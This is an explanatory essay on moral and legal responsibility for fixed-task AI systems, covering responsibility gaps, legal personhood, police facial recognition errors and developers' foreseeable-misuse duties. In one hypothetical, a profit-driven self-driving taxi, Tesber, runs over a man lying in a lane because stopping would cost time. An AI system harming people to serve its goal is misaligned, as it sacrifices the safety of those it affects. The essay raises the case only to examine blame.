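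Developers chose the network's data, target and training method, and training produced the rest. They may not know how the network will respond to an unusual patient until it encounters one. Because responsibility has a knowledge condition, their ignorance may reduce their blame. It does not make the network partly responsible, because the network did not choose what training produced either. "Full responsibility" here is best understood to mean that the designers, including the clinic manager who set the threshold, hold all of the responsibility between them. It does not mean that each of them deserves the maximum blame.

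A system can also change while its weights stay the same. A chatbot that stores notes on earlier conversations may behave differently in March than in January. The user sees this as learning, while the designer sees the notes as only more input to the same network. The comparison with an unmodifiable table no longer holds once a system can edit its own instructions or start a new round of training on data it has collected. Anyone assessing responsibility then needs to know what the system could change and who allowed it to. A developer's update is a different case, because people have replaced one table with another.

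*Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* proposes a test that deals with training directly. The test traces the system's rules back to whoever or whatever supplied them, then traces the supplier's own rules back in the same way, and so on. If every chain reaches a human outside the system after a finite number of steps, the system is not a moral agent and those humans hold the responsibility. A mousetrap fails the test immediately, and a machine-learning system fails slightly further along the chain because people wrote the program that adjusts its rules. The paper allows that neural networks might one day supply their own rules, but not if humans determined the weights by training them.

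The length of the chain makes no difference. If one machine built another that built a mousetrap, the people at the start would still be responsible for the mousetrap. A system could pass the test only by rewriting the rules that govern its own rewriting. Adult humans pass because the paper counts them among the suppliers of their own rules. It says little about why, though much of a person comes from genes and upbringing, and this is the weakest point of the test. A booking program with frozen weights fails whether or not humans do supply their own rules.

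### The comparison with lawyers

Johnson and Powers (2009), in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, argue that computers could, without being persons, share a form of agency with people who act for clients, such as lawyers, stockbrokers and performers' managers. These surrogate agents pursue a client's interests within the limits of a role, whereas most accounts of moral agency describe someone who pursues personal interests within moral limits. The client authorises a range of actions, provides information and hopes for a certain result, much as a user does with a program. For example, a stockbroker who sells shares when they fall to a price the client has named is doing what a simple trading program does.

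A client can sue a lawyer whose work falls below a standard of diligence or who exceeds her authority. Johnson and Powers suggest that people should develop similar standards for computer agents, perhaps before putting the agents into operation. One such standard might have forbidden the clinic's software to double-book any appointment that had no recorded reason for the visit.

But the comparison with a lawyer fails here, because she bears responsibility herself. She agreed to take the case, and she can refuse an improper instruction or resign. If the file is incomplete, it is often her job to find the missing facts, whereas whether a program has adequate information depends on the program and on the person it serves. She can also pay damages and lose her licence. The clinic's software could do none of these things. The power to refuse matters in practice, as Köbis and colleagues found when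 people resisted instructions to cheat.

The software acted for the clinic, not the bus driver, and an agent that serves only its client's interests offers little protection to anyone else. Professional rules limit what lawyers may do to the other side, but software with a fixed task has only the limits that its designers gave it.

### Does being designed rule out responsibility?

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) argue that even if engineers could build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values, it might still not be responsible, because of how it came to have these capacities. Their argument therefore does not depend on robots lacking a capacity that engineers might later add.

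They rely on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day. Her equally talented colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and prefers a broader one. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to erase Beth's values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant respect. Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots:

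1. An agent is responsible for an action only if it is autonomous with respect to the values behind it.
2. It is not autonomous if something else gave it those values and it cannot shed them.
3. Engineers give a robot its basic goals, and the robot cannot shed them.
4. The robot is therefore not responsible for actions that stem from those goals.

Unlike Beth, a new robot has no earlier values for brainwashers to erase. Mele's account covers this case too, through the example of a devil who creates an agent with certain values already in place. Learning doesn't make the robot responsible either, because it needs some goal before it will do anything, including learn. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a system adjusts its behaviour to get more of a numerical reward, and people decide what earns it.

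One objection is that genes and upbringing shape people too. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of influence matters. They imagine a soldier's son who grows up with his father's values and becomes a mercenary, then comes to hate the work and turns to peace activism. They doubt that a robot could give up its goals in this way. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they go further and present the argument as a conceptual point about all robots.

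Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, argues that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility. The argument draws on a debate about imaginary cases in which someone designs a person. *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2* describes one in which a goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She creates a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about through his own deliberation.

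De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, divide replies to such cases into two camps. Hard-liners say the manipulated person is responsible, while soft-liners say he is not and look for what sets him apart from ordinary people. Some soft-liners point to the manipulator, and others to the way the manipulation bypassed the person's capacities.

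Gudmunsen argues that each reply leaves room for responsible designed agents but places different demands on their designers. Those demands can be roughly inferred. For a hard-liner, the designers would only have to build an agent with the right capacities. If the problem is that a manipulator plans particular acts, the designers would have to avoid planning what the agent will do. If the problem is bypassing, the agent would need a real chance to examine and change its values. In a more cautious doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), Gudmunsen held that designed systems generally cannot be responsible, though some kinds of design might produce exceptions, and that the most promising route to responsible artificial agents was to let them evolve.

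Gudmunsen seems to be right about machines in general. People build robots that cannot abandon their goals, and that could change. But a system with a fixed task does not revise it, so the argument from being designed applies fully to the clinic's software. Only a hard-liner could resist that argument, and they would still have to show that a program that estimates absences has some ability to respond to moral reasons.

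### A ruthless taxi

In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue that AI systems can be blameworthy in a weaker sense, which they call the attributability sense. An agent is blameworthy in this sense if its conduct expresses a lack of good will, which makes it fitting to judge the agent badly and disapprove of it. The agent need not deserve punishment or owe anyone a justification.

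Altehenger and colleagues compare two taxi drivers. Travis, a human, cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Stopping would take time and nobody is watching, so he drives over the man. Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal is also profit. It registers the same facts, calculates that driving on is most efficient, and does so. They argue that if Travis is ruthless, so is Tesber, because the lack of any desire to avoid killing explains the death in both cases. They answer Hakli and Mäkelä by saying that an agent's history is irrelevant here, since a man whom evil neuroscientists have made ruthless is still ruthless.

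Their view might seem to make dogs and toddlers blameworthy too. They reply that a missing desire explains an act only if the agent could easily have had that desire. A toddler could not easily have had a sophisticated moral desire, but Tesber could, since a programmer might simply have added it. This reply strengthens the case against the programmer at least as much as the case against the car, because it implies that someone could easily have prevented the death.

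Even this thin blame fits the clinic's software poorly, since it is a stretch to say that a program that calculates a percentage desires anything. If the bus driver calls the software callous anyway, she may start a useful conversation, which Altehenger and colleagues count among the purposes of such blame. But she would still not know who owes her an explanation or compensation.

### Legal persons without minds

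Lawmakers can make something a legal person without believing that it has a mind. Companies are legal persons, and New Zealand gave the Whanganui River that status in 2017. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, argue that knowing what an AI system really is will not settle how to govern it. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. An AI agent might then be able to make contracts and face penalties but not vote.

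Leibo and colleagues use maritime law as their main model for treating an AI agent as a legal person. A ship's owner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and have it sold to pay a claim. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there is no owner to sue. If the agent were a legal person, a court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software.

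Requiring a human or corporate sponsor for every AI agent would be simpler, but Leibo and colleagues think this would fail because sponsors die or conceal themselves. Even a sponsor who can be found may argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. California bars defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, but they can still dispute whether what it did was foreseeable.

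Leibo and colleagues also suggest that agents might have to hold capital or insurance against the damage they cause. They take the idea from the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner could set aside for a slave to do business with. The owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund.

That limit shows how personhood could protect people from liability. Suppose a company gives a risky agent a fund of $10,000 to pay for any harm it causes, and the agent causes a loss of $200,000. The company keeps its profits and the injured person bears most of the loss. The law would then have accepted Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. Leibo and colleagues point out that an agent facing a penalty could clone itself under new credentials, much as dishonest traders set up "phoenix companies" to escape their debts. Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility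 in artificial intelligence*, traces the ethical risk of AI to the displacement of human responsibility, and a badly designed form of personhood would write that displacement into law.

Defenders can reply that the proposal is mainly for agents with no identifiable owner, where there is nobody to shield. Lawmakers could also require any owner who is later identified to pay whatever the fund does not cover. That condition makes the proposal reasonable, since injured people could otherwise be worse off than they are now.

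Courts may not need to create a new kind of legal person to deal with AI conduct that looks intentional. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, accept that AI systems are not legal persons and lack minds in any conventional sense. They argue that legal intent has never simply described someone's inner state, since courts routinely infer and impute it. A court could therefore consider what a system was, in effect, aiming at while still requiring a company to pay.

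Most systems with fixed tasks do not need legal personhood, because there is already someone else to hold liable. The clinic's software, for example, has an identifiable owner and a supplier under contract. Penalizing the software would also achieve nothing. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects* distinguishes blame that someone deserves from blame that is appropriate because it is likely to improve the agent's conduct. Even the second kind does not suit a program with frozen weights, which cannot learn from a fine. The fine could change only what the clinic and its supplier do, so a court might as well impose it on them.

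## Judging the task itself: surveillance systems

A system with a fixed task bears no responsibility, so the people who set the task have to justify it. They can say they wanted something else if the system malfunctions, but if it works as intended, the question is whether anyone should have set that task. Police facial recognition is a good test case because people object to the task itself, to how its errors are distributed among people, and to what else the police might do with it.

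Police use facial recognition in two ways. In a live deployment, cameras scan the faces of people walking past, and software compares them with a watch list. Officers nearby get an alert when the similarity between a face and a photo on the list exceeds a threshold. In a retrospective search, a detective submits a picture of an unknown suspect, and the software returns the most similar faces from a database, such as a collection of driving licence photos.

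A system that works as intended can wrong people in three ways. The task may be impermissible in itself, as when a government uses cameras to identify people who attended a lawful protest. The task may be permissible, but the system's errors may fall unfairly on some people. Or an organisation may use a system built for a permissible task for something else.

As with the hospital algorithm that predicted cost, it helps to ask what would still be wrong if the system never made a mistake. Perfect accuracy would resolve a complaint about errors, but it would leave the protesters worse off, because the cameras would never miss anyone. Nor would it resolve a complaint about a change of use, which depends on why the organisation installed the system and how it uses the system now.

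### Scanning everyone to find a few

The police defend live facial recognition by pointing to its results. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) credits the cameras with 962 arrests in London between September 2024 and September 2025. More than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls, including rape suspects. Lindsay Chiswick, who leads the work nationally, told the press, according to Biometric Update, that the cameras had helped take more than 1,700 dangerous offenders off the streets since the start of 2024. Defenders can add that officers have always carried photographs of wanted people and looked for them in crowds.

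Big Brother Watch (2025), a British civil liberties group, objects to the scanning itself. It calls the cameras a mass surveillance tool that could make London feel like "an open prison", and points out that police scanned over three million people in a year. It also reads the police report as showing that most people the cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. On this view, the comparison with an officer with a photograph is weak, because the cameras measure every face that passes, while an officer studies a few faces and forgets them.

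The arrest figures show that the cameras find people, but not how many of them officers would have found anyway. The figures also give a rough idea of the scale of the intrusion. Across London, police scanned more than 3,000 faces for each arrest. In Westminster in 2025, they scanned more than a million faces and made 147 arrests, or about one arrest for every 7,000 faces.

Whether that is too many depends on how much a scan harms the person scanned. A scan does very little harm if the police delete the measurements at once and nobody looks at them, but if they keep the measurements, each scan adds to a record of where people go. The watch list also matters. A list of fifty people wanted for rape, used at one station for an afternoon, is much easier to justify than a list of nearly 17,000 people, the size given in the force's deployment record for January 2026. Live facial recognition therefore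 seems permissible in some forms and impermissible in others. The police have to justify each combination of list, place and rules for keeping data, and they can't do that by citing an arrest total for the whole city.

In the United States, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wants lawmakers to ban police use of facial recognition, as Boston, Minneapolis and San Francisco have done. Its argument in *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* relies mainly on wrongful arrests, so it would be weaker if the arrests stopped, while Big Brother Watch's objection to scanning everyone would still apply in full.

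### Two thresholds and 100,000 faces

Suppose cameras scan 100,000 faces in a day, and ten of them belong to people on the watch list. The police can choose between two thresholds. At the lower threshold, the system flags 90 per cent of the people on the list and one in 1,000 of everyone else. At the higher one, it flags 80 per cent and one in 10,000.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
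| People on the list whom the system flags | 9 | 8 |
| People on the list whom it misses | 1 | 2 |
| Other people whom it flags | about 100 | about 10 |
| Chance that a flagged person is on the list | about 8% | about 44% |

A false-alert rate of one in 1,000 sounds excellent, yet with the lower threshold more than nine out of ten alerts are wrong. The reason is the base rate, meaning the share of passers-by who are on the list. Here it is one in 10,000, so even rare errors among the other 99,990 people outnumber the correct alerts. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of listed people whom the system flags and *f* the share of other people whom it flags, the chance that an alert is correct is

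*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Alerts from the same software with the same settings are therefore less likely to be correct on a street with fewer wanted people. If only five people on the list pass the cameras, the higher threshold gives four correct alerts and ten false ones, so the chance that a flagged person is on the list falls from 44 to 29 per cent.

Moving to the higher threshold spares about 90 innocent people and lets one more wanted person walk by. That is surely a good trade for a list of shoplifters, but it may not be for a list of people suspected of planning a murder. It also matters whether a person who triggers an alert is politely questioned or handcuffed.

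London's police record the threshold for each deployment, and it was 0.64 in the first entries for 2026. The people who choose such a threshold are rarely harmed by its errors. False alerts harm passers-by who look like somebody on the list, and misses harm the future victims of people who got away. Neither group chooses the threshold, so the police owe both a reason for it.

The official error rates are far lower than those in the example. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists four deployments on 6 and 8 January in which the cameras scanned about 61,000 faces and raised 33 alerts. Officers recorded none of the alerts as false. They made 15 arrests, took other action in four cases and no action in 14. In the year to September 2025, the force reported a false-alert rate of 0.0003 per cent, or about ten false alerts among more than three million faces, according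 to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

False-alert rates are easy to misread because they can be percentages of all faces scanned or only of alerts. South West Londoner reports that the rate fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025. Those figures must be percentages of alerts, since no camera wrongly flags 87.5 per cent of passers-by. The percentage of alerts is the one that matters to someone an officer has just stopped, because it bears on whether the officer has the right person.

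The two measures differed widely in a pilot by the British Transport Police. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the force scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones. The rate of false alerts per face scanned was about as low as the Metropolitan Police's, but the only alert was wrong. Perhaps nobody on the list walked through the stations, or some did and the cameras missed them. Police cannot tell from the alerts alone which happened, or how many wanted people the system misses.

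A false alert can harm someone even if it does not end in an arrest. London police stopped Shaun Thompson after the cameras wrongly flagged him. He showed them several identity documents, but they held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him. Thompson, who called the technology "stop and search on steroids", brought a legal challenge.

Eight of the ten people in the Metropolitan Police's false alerts were Black. The force replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Ten cases are few, but how likely this imbalance is to arise by chance depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were Black and everyone faced the same risk of a false alert, eight or more of the ten would be Black about 5 per cent of the time. If a fifth were Black, this would happen less than once in 10,000 times.

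Police using face recognition could stop innocent people from one group more often even if the software were equally accurate for every group. People are most often mistaken for someone who resembles them, so if a watch list contains many young Black men, young Black men who walk past the camera will have more lookalikes on it.

Defenders of the cameras can fairly say that officers and witnesses misidentify people too, probably more often. Ten false alerts in a year are a reason to treat the people the system flags better, but on their own they are not a strong reason to stop using it. An officer who knows that an alert can be wrong should let a man with three identity documents go.

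### "Only a lead"

The worst documented harms have come from retrospective searches in the United States. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, for allegedly stealing watches from a shop. Software had flagged his driving licence photo as a likely match for a man on security video. White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that the city agreed in June 2024 to pay him $300,000. Detroit police are known to have wrongly arrested three people, including Williams, after relying on the technology, and all three were Black.

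The settlement forbids Detroit police to arrest anyone based on a facial recognition result alone, or on a photo lineup that directly follows a search. The software has already picked someone who resembles the suspect, so a witness who points to him in the lineup may only be confirming the resemblance, not providing a second piece of evidence. The police also had to audit every case since 2017 in which they used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. FOX 2 Detroit's *Facial recognition false arrest of man by Detroit police wins settlement* quotes a police statement that only general policies applied when officers arrested Williams. The department has since required three independent sign-offs and allows officers to treat a match only as a tip.

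Similar cases continue to emerge elsewhere. In 2023 Florida police arrested a man named Dillon on suspicion of trying to entice a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, although he told them he had been more than 300 miles away. The authorities later cleared him, and he sued in June 2026. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. The true number is probably higher, because some people never learn that software picked them out.

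Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent six months in jail after software linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota that she says she did not commit. She is suing the city of Fargo and a detective (Ratanpal, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, 2026). She is asking for $10 million (ABC News, *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match*, 2026).

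The most recent ruling came from Kentucky in November 2026. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when the fraud took place. Osorio sued, accusing the detective of relying on a facial recognition match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge let the case go ahead, holding that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The court has not yet decided whether the detective relied on the match alone. According to Osorio's complaint, the department's own policy already treated a match as a lead that could not establish identity.

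Vendors defend themselves in the same terms. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Error Jailed a Grandmother; She Sues for $10M* (2026), an article by a company that sells such software, says that a match "works as a lead" and that a trained examiner and independent evidence should confirm it before anyone is accused. This is good advice, and it gives the defense some weight, because a detective has the power and the professional duty to check an alibi, and the vendor cannot do it for him.

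But a lead from a large database is weaker than it seems. Suppose a detective searches ten million licence photos with software that wrongly matches one in a million. The search will return about ten innocent people, even if the culprit's photo is not there. All ten will look like the person in the video, so a detective who compares the pictures by eye may become more confident without learning anything. Corroboration has to come from another source, such as phone records or a witness who knows the suspect.

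CaraComp's article appears on a page with a customer's testimonial about "99.5% accuracy", with no definition of accuracy. If the figure meant that the software wrongly matched one innocent face in 200, a search of ten million photos would return 50,000 wrong people. Buyers who see such a number may reasonably conclude that a match is close to proof, especially since people tend to trust a machine's output over other evidence.

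So the defence rebuts the accusation that the vendor made the arrest, but not that it should have foreseen it. After more than a dozen known cases, a vendor can foresee that some detectives will treat a lead as an identification. It could have the software return several candidates, state how many innocent lookalikes a search of that size is likely to produce, and ask for independent evidence before the detective can export a name. A vendor that does none of this and relies on a line in the manual has done nothing to make a foreseeable misuse harder.

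### When a system gets a new use

The police can change the task of a surveillance system already in use without changing its software, by adding a new kind of person to the watch list. Suppose a city installs cameras to find people wanted for violent crimes, and two years later adds people who owe parking fines. The reasons that justified the cameras don't apply to this new use. A change of use can also be an improvement, for instance if the police add a missing child. Either change needs its own justification, and whoever orders it becomes a designer of the new task.

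The developer may share the responsibility even if it never intended the new use. In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) examine civilian AI products that armies and armed groups later adopt. One example is Clearview AI's commercial facial recognition software, which Ukraine has used to identify dead soldiers and Russian infiltrators. They argue that developers are responsible for any reasonably foreseeable use.

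Two cases illustrate the principle. Suppose an evil machine kills a stranger whenever a certain person takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If she knows nothing about the machine, she is not to blame for the deaths. But someone who throws a rock at another person's head is to blame for the injury, even if he refuses to think about where the rock will land. A developer's blame likewise depends on what it could reasonably have foreseen, so a company does not avoid blame by not asking what its system might do.

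A hammer manufacturer can foresee that somebody will use a hammer as a weapon, yet few people would blame the manufacturer for an assault. Trusilo and Danks raise this objection themselves. They think AI differs from earlier technologies because it can enhance almost any other technology, including weapons. That suggests the harm could be greater, but it doesn't explain why foreseeing misuse is enough for blame with AI but not with hammers.

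Two further questions explain the difference better: how much the product adds to what the wrongdoer could have done anyway, and whether the maker could reasonably have made the misuse harder. A hammer adds little to what a vandal could do with a brick, and nobody can make one that drives nails but will not break a window. Facial recognition lets one officer search millions of faces in seconds, which no officer could do by eye, and the supplier can decide who gets an account and which databases they may search.

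Blame also depends on how specific the foreseeable use is. Trusilo and Danks hold that a developer can foresee that almost any civilian AI system might be used in conflict. If that were enough for blame, nearly every software company would share responsibility for the world's wars. A supplier that knows a particular police force has dropped its rule on corroborating evidence is much more to blame than one that knows only that some police are careless.

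Trusilo and Danks treat this responsibility as provisional, since developers can reduce or remove it by taking three steps.

1. Before release, the developer has both novices and experts try out the system, to measure how much it adds to what each group could already do. For a military use, the groups might be college students and experienced commanders.
2. It embeds hidden marks in the model's weights and outputs, so that investigators can trace a misused system to its source.
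3. It monitors how people use the system and reports misuse to a clearinghouse that the government runs.

Monitoring would probably do the most to limit misuse by the police. A supplier that hosts the searches could notice, for example, that a force runs hundreds of them after every demonstration. But a supplier that reviews police searches also learns whom the police suspect, so Trusilo and Danks dismiss privacy objections to monitoring too quickly when they argue that companies already make money from their users' data. An independent auditor could look for the same patterns without a company learning whom the police suspect.

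### Refusing a task or restricting it

A developer that foresees a wrongful use can refuse to supply the system, or supply it on conditions. A 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US defence department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) shows how much these options differ.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts of the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. The usage policy for the department's work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 27 February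 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

Anthropic was willing to work for the military, and its policy allowed the department to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It gave different reasons for the two limits it kept. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, a problem that a better model could fix. On surveillance, it argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A better model would not fix this second problem. Critics could still ask why the limit protected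 only Americans, if mass surveillance is wrong in itself.

The government's main argument was that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military uses lawful tools. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department beyond what the law requires and that the company wanted an approval role in operations. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If so, an officer in an emergency might have had to wait for a private company's answer, and a defence department could reasonably reject that.

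Thayer (2026) makes a related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute. Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty when a vendor it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. On this view, refusing to sell is more acceptable than selling with conditions.

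The courts have disagreed about the government's response. On 27 August the district court found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The court noted that the department was free to choose another vendor, and that it was undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority took seriously the risk that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

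On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court will probably grant the request.

Restricting a system by contract keeps its permissible uses available, but the developer has to rely on the buyer's promise. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits and could not see what the department asked Claude to do. If the department had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company might never have found out. Most of the blame would then have fallen on the department for breaking the agreement. But if a developer has good reason to expect a breach, the clause is no better a defence than a vendor's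 remark that a match is only a lead. Monitoring could strengthen the clause, but a customer with military secrets is unlikely to allow it. The developer therefore has to decide before the sale whether it trusts the buyer.

A company that refuses to supply a system knows that its product is not doing the harm, but its refusal may protect nobody. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns. A developer in that position is like a pilot who refuses to join the raid on Dresden when the city will be bombed without him. Refusing would protect the people under surveillance only if enough other suppliers also refused, or if lawmakers prohibited the task.

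Lawmakers have the better claim to decide because they answer to the people the government would watch. The Cato Institute argues on these grounds for leaving the question to Congress, and quotes the district judge's remark that disputes over government surveillance were "not for this Court to answer in this litigation". Until Congress acts, a contract for "all lawful uses" permits any surveillance that existing laws did not anticipate.

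## What developers could control and foresee

Anthropic and the US defence department argued over uses of Claude that both could describe in advance. In other cases, developers often argue that nobody could have predicted what their system would do. If that is true, the developer did not know the harm would happen and arguably had no control over it, so blame would be unfair.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, generalised this defence to machines that learn. He concluded that such machines will increasingly do harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines such a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility people can attribute under leading theories and how much strong intuitions suggest someone should bear. On that definition, a philosopher can close a gap either by finding a person who meets the conditions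 for responsibility or by showing that the intuition overstates how much responsibility someone should bear.

### From the manual to the learning machine

Matthias begins with ordinary machines, whose manufacturers describe in a manual how they will behave. The manual lets an operator decide what to do with the machine and predict the result. This gives the operator control, and by switching the machine on, the operator accepts responsibility for what follows. If a defect makes the machine behave differently, the operator has less control and responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Even a candle has a manual in this sense, because everybody knows how to use one. Someone who burns down his house with a working candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

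Sometimes neither is responsible. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost.

Matthias then imagines a vehicle that learns. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, notes how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the technician gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle was acting on experience it gathered on Mars. The argument runs as follows:

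1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. The operator has this control when the machine behaves as the manual describes. When a defect makes it behave differently, responsibility falls on the manufacturer.
3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it follows, so nobody can write a manual that describes its behaviour in advance.
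4. The operator of such a machine therefore lacks control. The manufacturer lacks it too, because the behaviour depends partly on the machine's surroundings and is not a defect.
5. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible.

Matthias adds that people will not give up these machines, because tasks such as automated diagnosis are too complex for simpler programs.

The claim that the behaviour is not a defect rests on how some machines learn. Matthias describes sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the control system has to learn to keep idle lifts waiting there, and afterwards it has to unlearn this. It learns by trial and error, so it cannot improve without making errors. Its creator cannot remove these errors and "must explicitly permit them".

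Programmers gradually lose control from one kind of system to the next. They can read and correct the rules in an expert system. A neural network's knowledge is spread across its weights, and people can find out what it will do only by testing it. If the network keeps learning in use, it may change within a day of the test. Genetic programming uses a process modelled on evolution to produce software that no person wrote. Finally, an agent may act where its maker cannot see it, so the maker may hear of a fault only much later.

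### False alarms for lung cancer

One of Matthias's own examples fits this argument badly. Researchers had built a system that learned to recognise cancer cells in microscope images of lung biopsies, and Matthias considers its use in poor rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Its makers tuned it to miss a cancer very rarely and took much less precaution against false alarms, which can cost a patient money and cause great distress. Matthias holds that the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm, provided everyone knows the machine's limitations beforehand. The programmer has done everything possible to prevent missed cancers, and society has accepted a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks.

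Suppose the system examines 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have cancer. On a cautious setting, it finds 19 of the cancers and wrongly flags 98 healthy people. On a stricter setting, it finds 17 and wrongly flags 20. The cautious setting finds two more cancers but also raises 78 more false alarms. The programmer cannot predict which healthy patients the system will flag, but he knows roughly how many there will be, because he chose the setting.

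So the programmer cannot plead ignorance. He has a justification rather than an excuse. Someone who offers an excuse says she could not have known or could not have helped it, while someone who offers a justification says she knew what she was doing and was right to do it. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life is responsible for the loss but deserves no blame. She owes the patient her reasons, and he can question them.

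People can question the programmer's reasons too. Saving two lives may justify 78 extra false alarms if a positive result leads to a second biopsy. It may not if the result leads straight to surgery to remove part of a lung. The programmer may also have had a better option. Because the system works from images, a clinic could send those it flags to a pathologist in a city, who would look at 117 cases instead of 1,000. Matthias dismisses the idea that an expert could check the diagnoses, because the system exists for places that have no expert, but this pathologist could work remotely. The programmer is therefore answerable for the false alarms, and he would be blameworthy if the trade-off was unreasonable or he concealed it. The appeal to society's acceptance is weak unless somebody told the patients, or people acting for them, about the trade-off.

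Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He notes that a manufacturer may know that 97 per cent of its lifts run close to their best performance, but thinks this statistic does not help to settle responsibility because it cannot rule out errors. But responsibility does not require predicting each harm individually. Suppose a company sells 100,000 kettles knowing that one in 10,000 will catch fire. Nobody would excuse the company because it could not tell which ten kettles those would be.

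### When the goal is fixed and the behaviour is learned

Matthias's argument applies only to machines whose rules change during use, and many systems with fixed tasks don't change. The clinic's booking software has frozen weights, like an agent that cannot modify its own table. Before release, the developer could have tested the software on any number of invented patients and seen the same estimates that the clinic would later see. Perhaps nobody at the software company knew how the program would treat a woman whose shifts changed every week, but someone could have found out in an afternoon. Testing cannot cover every possible patient, but the remaining ignorance excuses the developer only for results that a sensible choice of test cases would have missed.

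Other systems have a fixed goal and keep learning how to reach it. Their developers may be unable to predict what these systems will do, but they can often limit it. In another of Matthias's examples, a learning lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted that, but it had set the system to minimise total waiting time, which allows one very long wait if enough other people wait less. A rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited three minutes would have prevented the harm, whatever the system had learned. Matthias also imagines a robot dog that discovers that galloping saves its battery and then collides with a small child. Its designers could have capped its speed indoors without foreseeing the galloping.

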